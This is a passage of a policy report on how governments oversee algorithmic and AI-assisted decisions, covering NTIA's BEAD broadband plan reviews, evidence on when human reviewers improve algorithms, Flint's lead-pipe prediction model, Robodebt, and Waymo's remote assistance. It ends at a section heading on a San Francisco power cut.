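Total spending changed little. In the trade magazine Broadband Communities, the columnist Steven Ross compared 42 plans that states submitted with the versions that NTIA approved.

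| | Submitted plans | Approved plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $12.13 billion | $11.67 billion |
| All locations | 2,766,862 | 2,694,413 |
| Fibre | 1,760,588 | 1,766,937 |
| Satellite | 612,560 | 569,474 |
| Fixed wireless | 260,941 | 294,366 |
| Cable and other | 22,981 | 61,598 |

The review reduced spending by about $462 million, or 3.8 per cent, which Ross called "much ado about nothing". Satellite lost about 43,000 locations and fibre gained about 6,000, although critics had expected the review to push homes from fibre to satellite. Some of the apparent gains may come from better record-keeping, because about 110,000 locations in the submitted figures have no listed technology. Ross suspects that satellite companies had already connected some homes privately while the states waited.

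His comparison probably understates NTIA's influence. NTIA had asked some states to justify or renegotiate expensive projects while they were still drafting their plans, so the submitted versions already included some federal cuts. Changes that matter locally can also cancel out in national totals. If 5,000 homes in one state move from fibre to satellite and 5,000 in another move the other way, the totals stay the same.

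Telecompetitor also found mostly small changes in nine states. SpaceX and Amazon gained money in several of them, but SpaceX lost some in Arizona and Montana. The nine states were among the first to finish, perhaps because NTIA had questioned fewer of their awards. Telecompetitor had trouble obtaining the approved lists, and some states would not release them until every company had signed. NTIA said publishing the plans was "a big lift" because it had to remove confidential information first.

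Some changes came from states correcting their own errors rather than from federal pressure. In September 2025, eight states revised their plans, cutting a total of 59,710 locations and $148 million. Virginia accounted for more than 40,000 of those locations because its staff had mistakenly listed homes that were not due to receive BEAD money. Montana corrected errors in a data file. Attributing the whole reduction to NTIA's cost check would therefore greatly exaggerate the check's effect.

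The June rule had already changed much more than the later review did. Louisiana had planned fibre for 95 per cent of its locations, but this fell to 80 per cent after the extra bidding round. Fibre companies there also lowered their requests. Cooley puts the state's new construction budget at $498 million, compared with about $1.36 billion in an earlier plan, but the larger figure was Louisiana's entire BEAD allotment and may include spending on things other than networks. The rule change affected every bid, while the review, by the same federal agency, mostly affected the expensive ones.

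### After a state picks a winner

A winning bidder can still undo the result by refusing to sign the contract. In May 2026 Nebraska reopened bidding for 1,735 locations, 12 per cent of its total, after Amazon and two local companies backed out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon, Two Local ISPs Back Out of BEAD in Nebraska* (2026). The state said the new round would focus on quality and user experience.

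An award is harder to change once the contract is signed. In July 2026 NTIA asked states to reduce their satellite awards to match the new federal map data, but some states had already signed agreements with the satellite companies. Broadband Breakfast's *States Can’t Unilaterally Alter BEAD Contracts, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that NTIA then told states they could not change these agreements on their own. Correcting a data error in a signed award therefore required the consent of a company that might lose money as a result.

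NTIA was less protective of signed contracts when it made its deal with SpaceX in November. An agency official told Neenan that the agreements SpaceX had already signed with some states were "no longer on the table". It was unclear whether SpaceX would withdraw from them or NTIA would cancel them. Early in the year, according to Telecompetitor (2026), NTIA had said that a contract between a state and a company could not change the programme's rules, but NTIA's contract for SpaceX changed them.

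NTIA blamed the states, and *Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money But Keeping Locations in States* (Hearn, 2026) quotes an official who complained that many were "layering additional requirements" into their contracts. One state official agreed that the agency had described SpaceX's disputes accurately. Fifty sets of terms are a burden for a company that offers much the same service everywhere. But other national companies faced similar difficulties, and state officials found it strange that NTIA would make an exception for one. NTIA said Amazon could have the same terms if it also gave up its grants.

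SpaceX won the competition with bids above $0 and changed the terms afterwards. Rivals could respond with their own offers only if a state refused the deal. If SpaceX had bid $0 in the competition, no rival could have beaten it under the selection rule, and the 15 per cent band would have shrunk to zero.

The new round for missed homes will use a different limit, which NTIA has tied to each state's average BEAD award, including satellite, according to POTs and PANs. If a state awarded 70 per cent of its locations to fibre at $6,000 each and 30 per cent to satellite at $1,000 each, the average would be $4,500, too little for a typical fibre project there. Dawson expects few companies to be interested unless the homes are next to a project they are already building.

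### The rule that Congress did not receive

NTIA's power to redo the competition came from the June 2025 notice, and in December GAO questioned how the agency had adopted that notice. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has a special 60-day procedure for rejecting it. NTIA had not sent the notice, and Senator Michael Bennet asked GAO whether NTIA should have.

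GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment* (2025) concludes that the notice was a rule under the act. A rule is, broadly, an agency statement that sets policy for the future. The notice met this definition because it changed the criteria for choosing projects and forced states to cancel their provisional awards. The act exempts rules for particular named parties, rules about an agency's own management or staff, and procedural rules that have no substantial effect on outsiders. None of these covered an order to every state and territory. The Commerce Department did not give GAO its legal views, despite several invitations.

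GAO's opinion had little practical effect. GAO does not enforce the Congressional Review Act, and a senior GAO lawyer told Broadband Breakfast that the office took no position on what should happen next (*New BEAD Rules Subject to Congressional Review, GAO Finds*). Congress could have passed a resolution rejecting the notice, but President Trump could have vetoed it, and his party controlled both houses. NTIA kept approving plans under the notice until it had approved all 56.

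Companies that had lost awards had more reason than Congress to act. Cooley thought the risk of lawsuits was greatest in Louisiana, Nevada and Delaware, where NTIA had withdrawn approved plans. A fibre company that won the first competition but lost the second could argue that NTIA had no authority to order a repeat. Cooley knew of no such lawsuit at the time of writing, and noted that courts cannot enforce the act's requirements directly. It expected NTIA to fix the problem by submitting the notice in early 2026.

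The failure to submit the notice to Congress mattered because the notice changed which technology thousands of homes would get. Congress would probably have let it stand, but submitting it would have given legislators a formal chance to debate that choice before states spent months acting on it.

### The people who reviewed the plans

The case for giving a federal agency the last word depends partly on how carefully its staff review what the states send. In an April 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 18 of the 56 grants and found a problem in at least one step of the review for all 18. The auditors chose grants partly because they seemed risky, so the result does not show that all 56 had problems. The audit covers the planning documents that states submitted between 2022 and 2024, not the final awards or the cost check.

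Most of the problems concerned missing records. In 11 of the 18 cases, reviewers had not fully documented their conclusions about a state's five-year plan. The official files for ten grants lacked required documents on the state's main proposal, including the legal review in every case. NTIA said that regional directors had sometimes confirmed their own review in a meeting or through a messaging app, and it had no record of those conversations. The reviewers may have done the work properly, but nobody can now check, and a state that wanted to know why NTIA had demanded a change might not get a full answer.

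NTIA used both contractors and its own staff for the reviews. Contractors told the auditors that their only training was a walk-through of the written procedures, and NTIA could not document training for the reviewers of any of the 18 applications. NTIA's lawyers also decided which records the auditors could see. This delayed the audit and may have hidden other problems.

NTIA's reviews were also slow, averaging 211 days for the second volume of a state's initial proposal, including the time the state spent answering comments. NTIA had set itself a deadline only for reviewing the five-year plans, and it missed that deadline for 10 of the 18. It accepted all the recommendations but blamed the delays on the Biden administration's requirements. It pointed out that it now gave states 90 days to submit a final plan and itself 90 days to review one. For a state that submitted on time, those periods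 ended in December 2025. Three plans were still unapproved in March 2026, and NTIA gave its last approval in August.

There is little documented use of AI in these decisions. Under the June 2025 notice, states must score applications by cost and a few fixed criteria. The audit describes human reviewers, and the autumn check used a conventional cost model. The notice also requires states to use a federal screening tool for environmental permits, which helps them identify projects that qualify for a simpler review but does not choose the winners. NTIA hoped the tool would let it approve about 90 per cent of projects within two weeks. Staff may have used language models to summarise or check applications without reporting it, particularly after the audit period ended in 2024.

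Many of the faults that the auditors found were preventable without AI. For example, an ordinary program could have held a grant file until someone added the legal review, although NTIA could not have used it to check whether the lawyer had read the plan carefully.

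## When human review improves an algorithm's recommendation

A reviewer who changes an algorithm's recommendation may correct a mistake or introduce one. NTIA sent some states' plans back for changes, but its incomplete records make it hard to tell how many changes were improvements. Researchers have measured the effects of review more carefully in fields such as child welfare and hiring. The closest infrastructure case is Flint, Michigan, where the city stopped using a model that predicted where to dig for lead pipes.

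### Corrections and spoiled answers

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations about which homes lack broadband, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those errors but also wrongly changes 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. The review therefore reduces the number of correct recommendations from 900 to 870.

More generally, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. Review increases the number of right answers only if

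*wc* > (1 − *w*)*s*

The reviewer therefore does harm if *s* is greater than *wc* ÷ (1 − *w*). In the example, this break-even rate is 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 6.7 per cent of the right answers. A reviewer who changed only 50 of the 900 right answers would leave the office with 10 more right answers than the algorithm alone. Robohub's calculation of when checking is worthwhile covers only the case in which *s* is zero.

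The break-even rate falls quickly as the software improves. The table assumes that the reviewer always corrects 60 per cent of the wrong answers.

| Accuracy of the software | Corrections per 1,000 recommendations | Break-even rate for spoiling right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 180 | 25.7% |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre algorithm's recommendations can make a better algorithm's recommendations worse. An agency that buys better software should therefore test its reviewers again.

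Review can be worthwhile even when it adds more mistakes than it corrects, if the corrections are valuable enough. Suppose each of the 60 corrections is worth $5,000 because it restores a home that the software wrongly excluded, and each of the 90 new mistakes wastes $1,000 on a home that already has service. Review then gains $300,000 and loses $90,000, so it is worthwhile if the reviewer costs less than $210,000. If the two values are swapped, review loses $390,000, not counting the reviewer's cost. With these error counts and before that cost, review breaks even when a correction is worth 1.5 times as much as a new mistake costs.

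An office can also choose which recommendations to review. Suppose the software flags 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 70 of the 100 wrong ones. If the same reviewer checks only those 200, they correct 42 wrong recommendations and change 13 right ones to wrong. The office gains 29 right recommendations instead of losing 30, and the reviewer checks only a fifth as many. This depends on the software flagging wrong recommendations more often than right ones, which an agency would have to test.

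### People, software and the two together

Experiments broadly fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and software did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output.

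On average, people working with software did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that gap would be 2.3 points. The result depended heavily on which was better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the software, but fell 0.54 short of the software alone when the software was better.

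In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, software detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people working alone with 55 per cent, and people who saw the software's answers with 69 per cent. When people departed from the software's answers, they introduced more errors than they corrected. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the software was again 73 per cent accurate, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the software's help, so they corrected more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

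These results are partly out of date because most of the experiments tested conventional software rather than generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The average loss may already have been shrinking. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. The researchers used AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers, and the agents had included 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. This second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers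 checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably weaker than those an agency could use today.

Which of these figures matters depends on whether the law requires a person to decide. If it does, an agency should compare how well its staff decide with and without AI, and the evidence favours giving them AI. If the agency may let software decide alone, it should ask whether its staff improve on the software's decisions, and on average they have not.

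The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In a grant office, software could check prices and coverage data while an engineer judged whether a hillside would block a radio signal. The evidence is still limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the newer result does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

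Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. People and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants received feedback, and slightly worse when they didn't.

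Feedback seemed to matter most when the software also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people and software together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they performed about 0.3 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included no gain. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make bad advice convincing until people see how often the advice is wrong. No experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

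### Staff who caught faulty scores

Laboratory volunteers may behave differently from experienced staff handling real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The software marked some of the highest-scoring cases as "mandatory" investigations, but workers could decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

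A fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording a zero instead of the correct value. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers calculated the correct scores. They then examined 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had wrongly marked. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests the workers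 had noticed real danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

The result for wrongly flagged cases is less impressive. If 100 of 1,000 mandatory flags were wrong, then at the reported rates workers would decline to investigate 43 of those cases, but also about 297 of the 900 correctly flagged ones. Review would do far more harm than good if every correct flag deserved an investigation, but some may not have, because even a correctly calculated score is only a forecast. Workers also had to consider what the caller said and how many investigators were available. The study therefore shows that workers could partly distinguish faulty scores from sound ones, but not that their overrides improved decisions overall.

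De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers noticed errors. The workers had access to the original records, which still showed the correct information, and time to check them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. A new employee who has always worked with a score might rely on it more. The researchers could not test any of these explanations, because every worker had the same system.

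### Selective trust and discrimination

Officials may also follow advice selectively. In a survey experiment with a mock algorithm, 124 police officers showed no general automation bias, but they seemed more inclined to trust advice that matched their own judgement. In two experiments on rating teachers, participants did not automatically accept a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In one of them, however, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They treated predictions from algorithms and human experts in much the same way.

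Reviewers could trust the software more when it assesses some towns than others. If they correct errors against one town more often than errors against another, the final awards will be unfair even if the software makes the same number of mistakes about both. An agency should therefore compare override rates between groups as well as count overrides.

In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people would counteract discrimination by software. Some of the 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, from Italy and Germany, received advice from a program designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either program, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair program reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

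EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presented the work as a reason to go beyond human checks. That seems right for this kind of bias, because someone who sees one application at a time can hardly notice that a program rejects too many women, while an analyst with 1,000 results can count the rejections.

Under the override condition, if a reviewer changes right and wrong recommendations equally often, *c* equals *s*, and review helps only when more than half of the recommendations are wrong. Few agencies would knowingly use a program that was wrong that often. The experiment compared advice from two programs, so it did not measure *c* and *s* directly, but it gives little reason to expect that reviewers will reliably spot a biased recommendation.

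### Lead pipes in Flint

In 2014, officials switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River to save money. They failed to treat the water properly, so it released lead from old service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the water main. The city set out to replace the lines but did not know which ones contained lead. Its records included water-damaged, hand-drawn maps, and almost as many entries were wrong as right.

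Volunteer computer scientists, with some funding from Google, built a model to predict where the lead pipes were. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a statistical model that adapts to new information. Each dig revealed what one pipe was made of, and the team used the result to improve the next predictions. Crews had mostly dug where they expected lead, so the team worried that the model would overestimate how common lead was elsewhere. The team asked the city to sample other areas by exposing pipes with water jets, which cost at most $300 per home, compared with at least $2,500 for an ordinary excavation.

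By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70.5 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The city then hired the engineering company AECOM, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, AECOM's crews had checked another 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 14.9 per cent. These counts include galvanised steel pipes, which the city also replaced.

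Water Online (2019) gives slightly different numbers, with a fall in the rate from 80 to 21 per cent. The 80 per cent matches the last few months of 2017, when the model was at its best. The 21 per cent is harder to explain, because Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, found that the rate was below 20 per cent in every month of 2018. They helped build the model and had an interest in its success, but they used public excavation records.

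AECOM's project manager said the company had received only a "heat map" of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's creators, said his team had offered a score for every address, and that the manager had not answered his five emails. Mayor Karen Weaver also wanted crews to work in every ward and to dig at every house on selected blocks. Residents had complained that crews had checked a neighbour's pipe but not theirs. After officials had dismissed complaints about the water for years, many people did not want to hear that a computer model had rated their home as probably safe.

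In mid-2018, crews found lead in pipes that had looked like copper when they exposed only a small section with water jets. Weaver then ordered full excavations. This corrected a fault in the inspection evidence that the model could not have detected, because it learned from the same inspections. Full excavation made each check more expensive but did not require the city to dig where lead was unlikely.

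The choice of where to dig did more to lower the success rate. Webb and colleagues report that AECOM's crews made 1,565 excavations in the five voting precincts where they dug most, and only 74 in the five where the model predicted lead at the highest share of homes. They made none in one precinct where the predicted share was 93 per cent. The model's estimate was too high in the five heavily excavated precincts, where it predicted about 300 replacements and crews made only about 130. But when crews dug in precincts with high predictions, they found lead at 87 to 100 per cent of homes.

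These misses were expensive. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for an excavation that found nothing to replace. If a share *r* of digs finds lead, the average cost of each replacement is

$5,000 + $3,000 × (1 ÷ *r* − 1)

Each replacement costs about $6,300 when 70 per cent of the holes crews dig uncover a line that needs replacing. The cost rises to $22,000 when that rate is 15 per cent, because crews dig between five and six unnecessary holes for every line they replace.

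### How much of the fall was due to dropping the model

The fall from 70 to 15 per cent exaggerates the effect of dropping the model, because crews had already replaced many of the lines that were easiest to find. Flint's final count allows a rough correction. According to the city's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*, crews eventually excavated at about 31,930 addresses. They replaced 11,600 lines, found copper at 18,950 addresses and disconnected 1,380 lines, including those of owners who refused access or could not be found.

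Subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves 23,097 addresses and 5,372 replacements. Of those addresses, 23 per cent needed a new line if none of the disconnected lines contained lead, and 29 per cent did if all of them contained it. Crews who chose addresses at random in 2018 would therefore have found lead roughly a quarter of the time. AECOM's rate of 15 per cent was worse, which supports a statistical analysis submitted to the court at the time.

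Even a perfect model could not have maintained the 2017 rate over 10,531 more digs, because there was not enough lead left. Those digs would have found between 5,372 and 6,752 lines, a rate of 51 to 64 per cent. The different agencies' counts may not match exactly, but they suggest that AECOM's 15 per cent should be compared with a rate well below 70 per cent.

The main harm to Flint was delay. If the 2018 digs had found lead 40 per cent of the time, about 2,600 more households would have had safe pipes by the end of that year. Water Online put the cost of reburying copper pipes in 2018 at $19.4 million, but the city eventually dug at nearly every address, so it would have paid for most of those digs anyway.

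The city could use the model and still check every house, as residents wanted. Schwartz told Michigan Public (2019) that he supported checking every line, and that the model could help the city use its resources efficiently in the meantime. People in low-risk areas would have waited longest for proof that their water was safe, which mattered because residents had little reason to trust officials. The city could have reduced this problem by reserving, say, a tenth of the digs for those areas. These digs would also have made the model's training data more representative.

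The city resumed using the model under outside pressure. The state, which reimbursed the city for the work, said it would suspend payments. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued on behalf of residents. In February 2019 the parties amended their settlement to require a more efficient search, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Success rates then returned almost to their earlier level.

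In mid-2025, the city finished the work that the settlement required, but by then it had discovered roughly 500 more lead lines, according to State of Michigan (2026). This partly supports the mayor's wish for a complete search, because a programme that stopped after the homes most likely to have lead lines might have missed some of them. Crews checked the last line in July 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that they also cut off water to the last property whose owner had refused an inspection.

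### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Flint's officials set aside useful predictions, whereas Australia's government relied too heavily on software in Robodebt, a scheme introduced in the mid-2010s to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Staff had previously investigated when a person's tax records did not match the income they had reported. Under Robodebt, software calculated many debts without that investigation, and recipients had to prove the calculations wrong.

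The software's central error was to average a year's income evenly across every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost their job, and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that they had failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment. A staff member with the person's payslips could have seen the mistake in minutes.

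In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to repay about A$721 million. The override condition shows why removing the checks was so damaging, because almost any competent check would have met it. If half of the debts were wrong, a reviewer who corrected 60 per cent of the wrong ones could cancel up to 60 per cent of the valid ones without reducing the number of correct decisions.

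Restoring individual checks would not have been enough if managers had told staff to accept averaged income as proof, because staff would have repeated the software's error by hand. Somebody also needed the authority to stop the use of averaged income as proof.

### Rules that assume review works

Many governments require human review without evidence that it helps. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty prohibit or restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy such a rule by adding a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software. Green argues that this makes matters worse, because the reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and gives the agency someone to blame.

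Green proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions before it begins. The agency would explain why an algorithm suits the task and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green also does not want agencies to rely on algorithms alone. If an algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, he would not let the agency use it, even with a human reviewer.

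The proposal would be demanding for a small broadband office, which might have to run an experiment before it could use a simple program for finding doubtful map entries. A state or federal agency could reduce that burden by sharing test results. Another difficulty is that Green's rule applies when an agency adopts an algorithm, but Flint did its damage by abandoning one. The city should arguably have had to show that AECOM's method found more lead than the model, or explain why equal treatment of the wards justified finding less.

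The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, also thinks that officials expect too much of human oversight. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists common assumptions that it considers mistaken, including these six:

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will face only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
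| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI suggested the wrong answer |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's forecasts of reoffending |
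| The supervisor has the authority to change the result | Outside advisers could not alter how Britain's exam regulator used a grading algorithm in 2020 |
| People and machines do better together | Pilots struggled to override an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX before two fatal crashes |

The examples vary in strength. In the radiology study, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms, and even experienced ones did worse after bad advice. The Durham case rests on observers' impressions, and officers who often agreed with the program may simply have thought it was right. The Boeing crashes show what poor training and a badly designed system can do. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are better evidence for the broader claim that people and machines work badly together.

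### Time, information, authority and training

The case for giving reviewers enough time is strong but mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on software. An official who signs 400 awards in a four-hour afternoon has 36 seconds for each, barely enough to read the applicant's name and the price. Extra time helps only if the official has something to check the recommendation against.

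Independent information is probably more important. Allegheny's workers could see correct records that the software had misread. In a broadband office, the equivalent might be a photograph of the nearest cable or a customer's bill. Showing reviewers the same federal map again would add nothing. Explanations from the software are a weaker substitute because they usually depend on the same data. The 2024 analysis found no clear benefit from explanations. The 2026 analysis linked them to larger improvements over people working alone, but that does not show that explanations helped people outperform the AI.

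Reviewers can correct an algorithm's recommendation only if they have the authority to change it. In the British exam case, the algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's advisory group could not change how it was applied. Flint's mayor had plenty of authority, but more authority does not make a reviewer more accurate. Research described by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people show less automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions, so agencies should probably give reviewers both the power to override the algorithm and a duty to explain their decisions.

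The evidence for training reviewers is strongest when the training includes feedback. In three experiments, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI if they received useful information about its accuracy. Instead of lecturing new reviewers on automation bias, an agency could have them practice on old cases with known outcomes and tell them after each decision whether they were right.

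No one has proved that any of these conditions makes government reviewers better than the software they supervise. The evidence for feedback and a sensible division of labour is encouraging but correlational, and the evidence on time, records and authority comes mainly from related tasks and single cases.

### From single cases to networks

Most of the experiments concern separate decisions, such as whether one review is fake. Some infrastructure decisions are similar. For example, an inspector can establish whether a home has service or a pipe contains lead. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such diagnostic tasks from forecasts, where even the best judge will sometimes be wrong. Predicting whether a broadband company will default is a forecast, and statistical models usually make more accurate forecasts than people do. Staff who review default predictions should therefore need a specific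 reason to depart from them, such as news that the company has lost its main lender.

Feedback also arrives at very different speeds. A crew in Flint knew what a pipe was made of as soon as they had exposed enough of it. A grants officer may wait years to learn whether a company will finish its network, and will never learn how the rejected bidder would have done, so the officer could make hundreds of awards without discovering that their overrides were usually mistaken.

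Changing one network award can also force changes to others. In the example of areas A and B, where a joint bid of $600,000 won, an official who preferred the separate bidder for B would also have to accept the separate bid for A, and the override would cost the state $100,000 more. A reviewer who sees only area B cannot account for the added cost, so software should recalculate the whole plan before anyone approves the change.

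An agency can measure its reviewers on the parts of the work that have checkable answers. It could send inspectors to 1,000 homes, mix those homes into the reviewers' normal work, and count how many wrong recommendations the reviewers correct and how many right ones they spoil. A smaller test would be cheaper but could mislead. If it contained only 20 wrong recommendations and a reviewer corrected 12, the reviewer's true correction rate could easily be as low as 40 per cent or as high as 80 per cent. With software that is 90 per cent accurate, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the errors improves the results only if they spoil less than 4.4 per cent of the right answers. At a correction rate of 80 per cent, that limit rises to 8.9 per cent. The agency therefore might not know whether a reviewer who spoiled 6 per cent was helping.

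## Autonomous vehicles and traffic systems: decisions too fast for approval

People control driverless cars mostly by deciding in advance where and when a fleet may run, or by helping a car after it has stopped, because nobody can approve a car's next move in time.

### The car, the fleet and the street

California has the most detailed record of how companies and governments share this control. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs a large service there under permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions a company may run driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge passengers.

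| Decision | Time available | Who makes it | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's next move | Fractions of a second | The company's software | The DMV and federal safety regulators, mostly in advance |
| The fleet's routes and service area | Minutes to months | The company | The DMV, the CPUC and, in an emergency, local officials |
| The rules for a street | Months or years | The city, within state law | The state |

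One event can involve all three levels. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a bus lane to let someone out. The software chose the spot, the company decided to accept rides on that street, and the city provided no loading bay nearby. The city can change thousands of stops by painting a loading bay, without access to the company's code.

Waymo decides each day how many cars to send out, but only within an area the state has approved. *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (CBS News, 2025) reports that the DMV enlarged this area in November 2025. In Northern California, it had covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego. Such approvals can be slow. CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing in August, 198 days after Waymo first submitted it and three months after Waymo added more material.

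### What happens when a car requests help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Waymo gave one of the more detailed replies, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with the others.

A Waymo car's software sends a request for assistance when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could carry on alone. No assistant watches a particular car, so Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant whom the company has certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Roughly half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

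The assistant can look through the car's cameras and check its sensors. The software may send the assistant a multiple-choice question, and the assistant can suggest a path for the car, according to ABC15, a television station in Phoenix. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, and others are about how to get around an obstacle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend.

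An answer usually arrives within seconds. The software controls the car in the meantime, and Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. It can also reject the reply. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. After answering, the assistant moves on to the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

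Waymo's assistants do not steer the cars. A specialist team in the United States has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

Under this arrangement, the software can often proceed without an answer and nobody is watching for trouble, so a human is neither fully in the loop nor on it. An assistant can help only when the software registers uncertainty. If it classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it may never send a request.

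Assistants can also make a safe situation worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a case that federal investigators examined, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The software could have rejected the advice but followed it. The assistant in such a case could easily become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an error the software should have caught.

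All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative because its software resolves most of them itself, and it treated the detailed figures as trade secrets. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers, and he criticizes Waymo's wording further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026). The rate of requests matters more than what these workers are called, because a fleet that needs one answer per car per day can survive a shortage of assistants far more easily than one that needs ten an hour.

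Markey's office also worried about transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way, depending on the company. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Such delays matter a great deal when someone is driving remotely, but much less when a stopped car needs advice, because it may wait far longer for a free assistant.

### The San Francisco power cut

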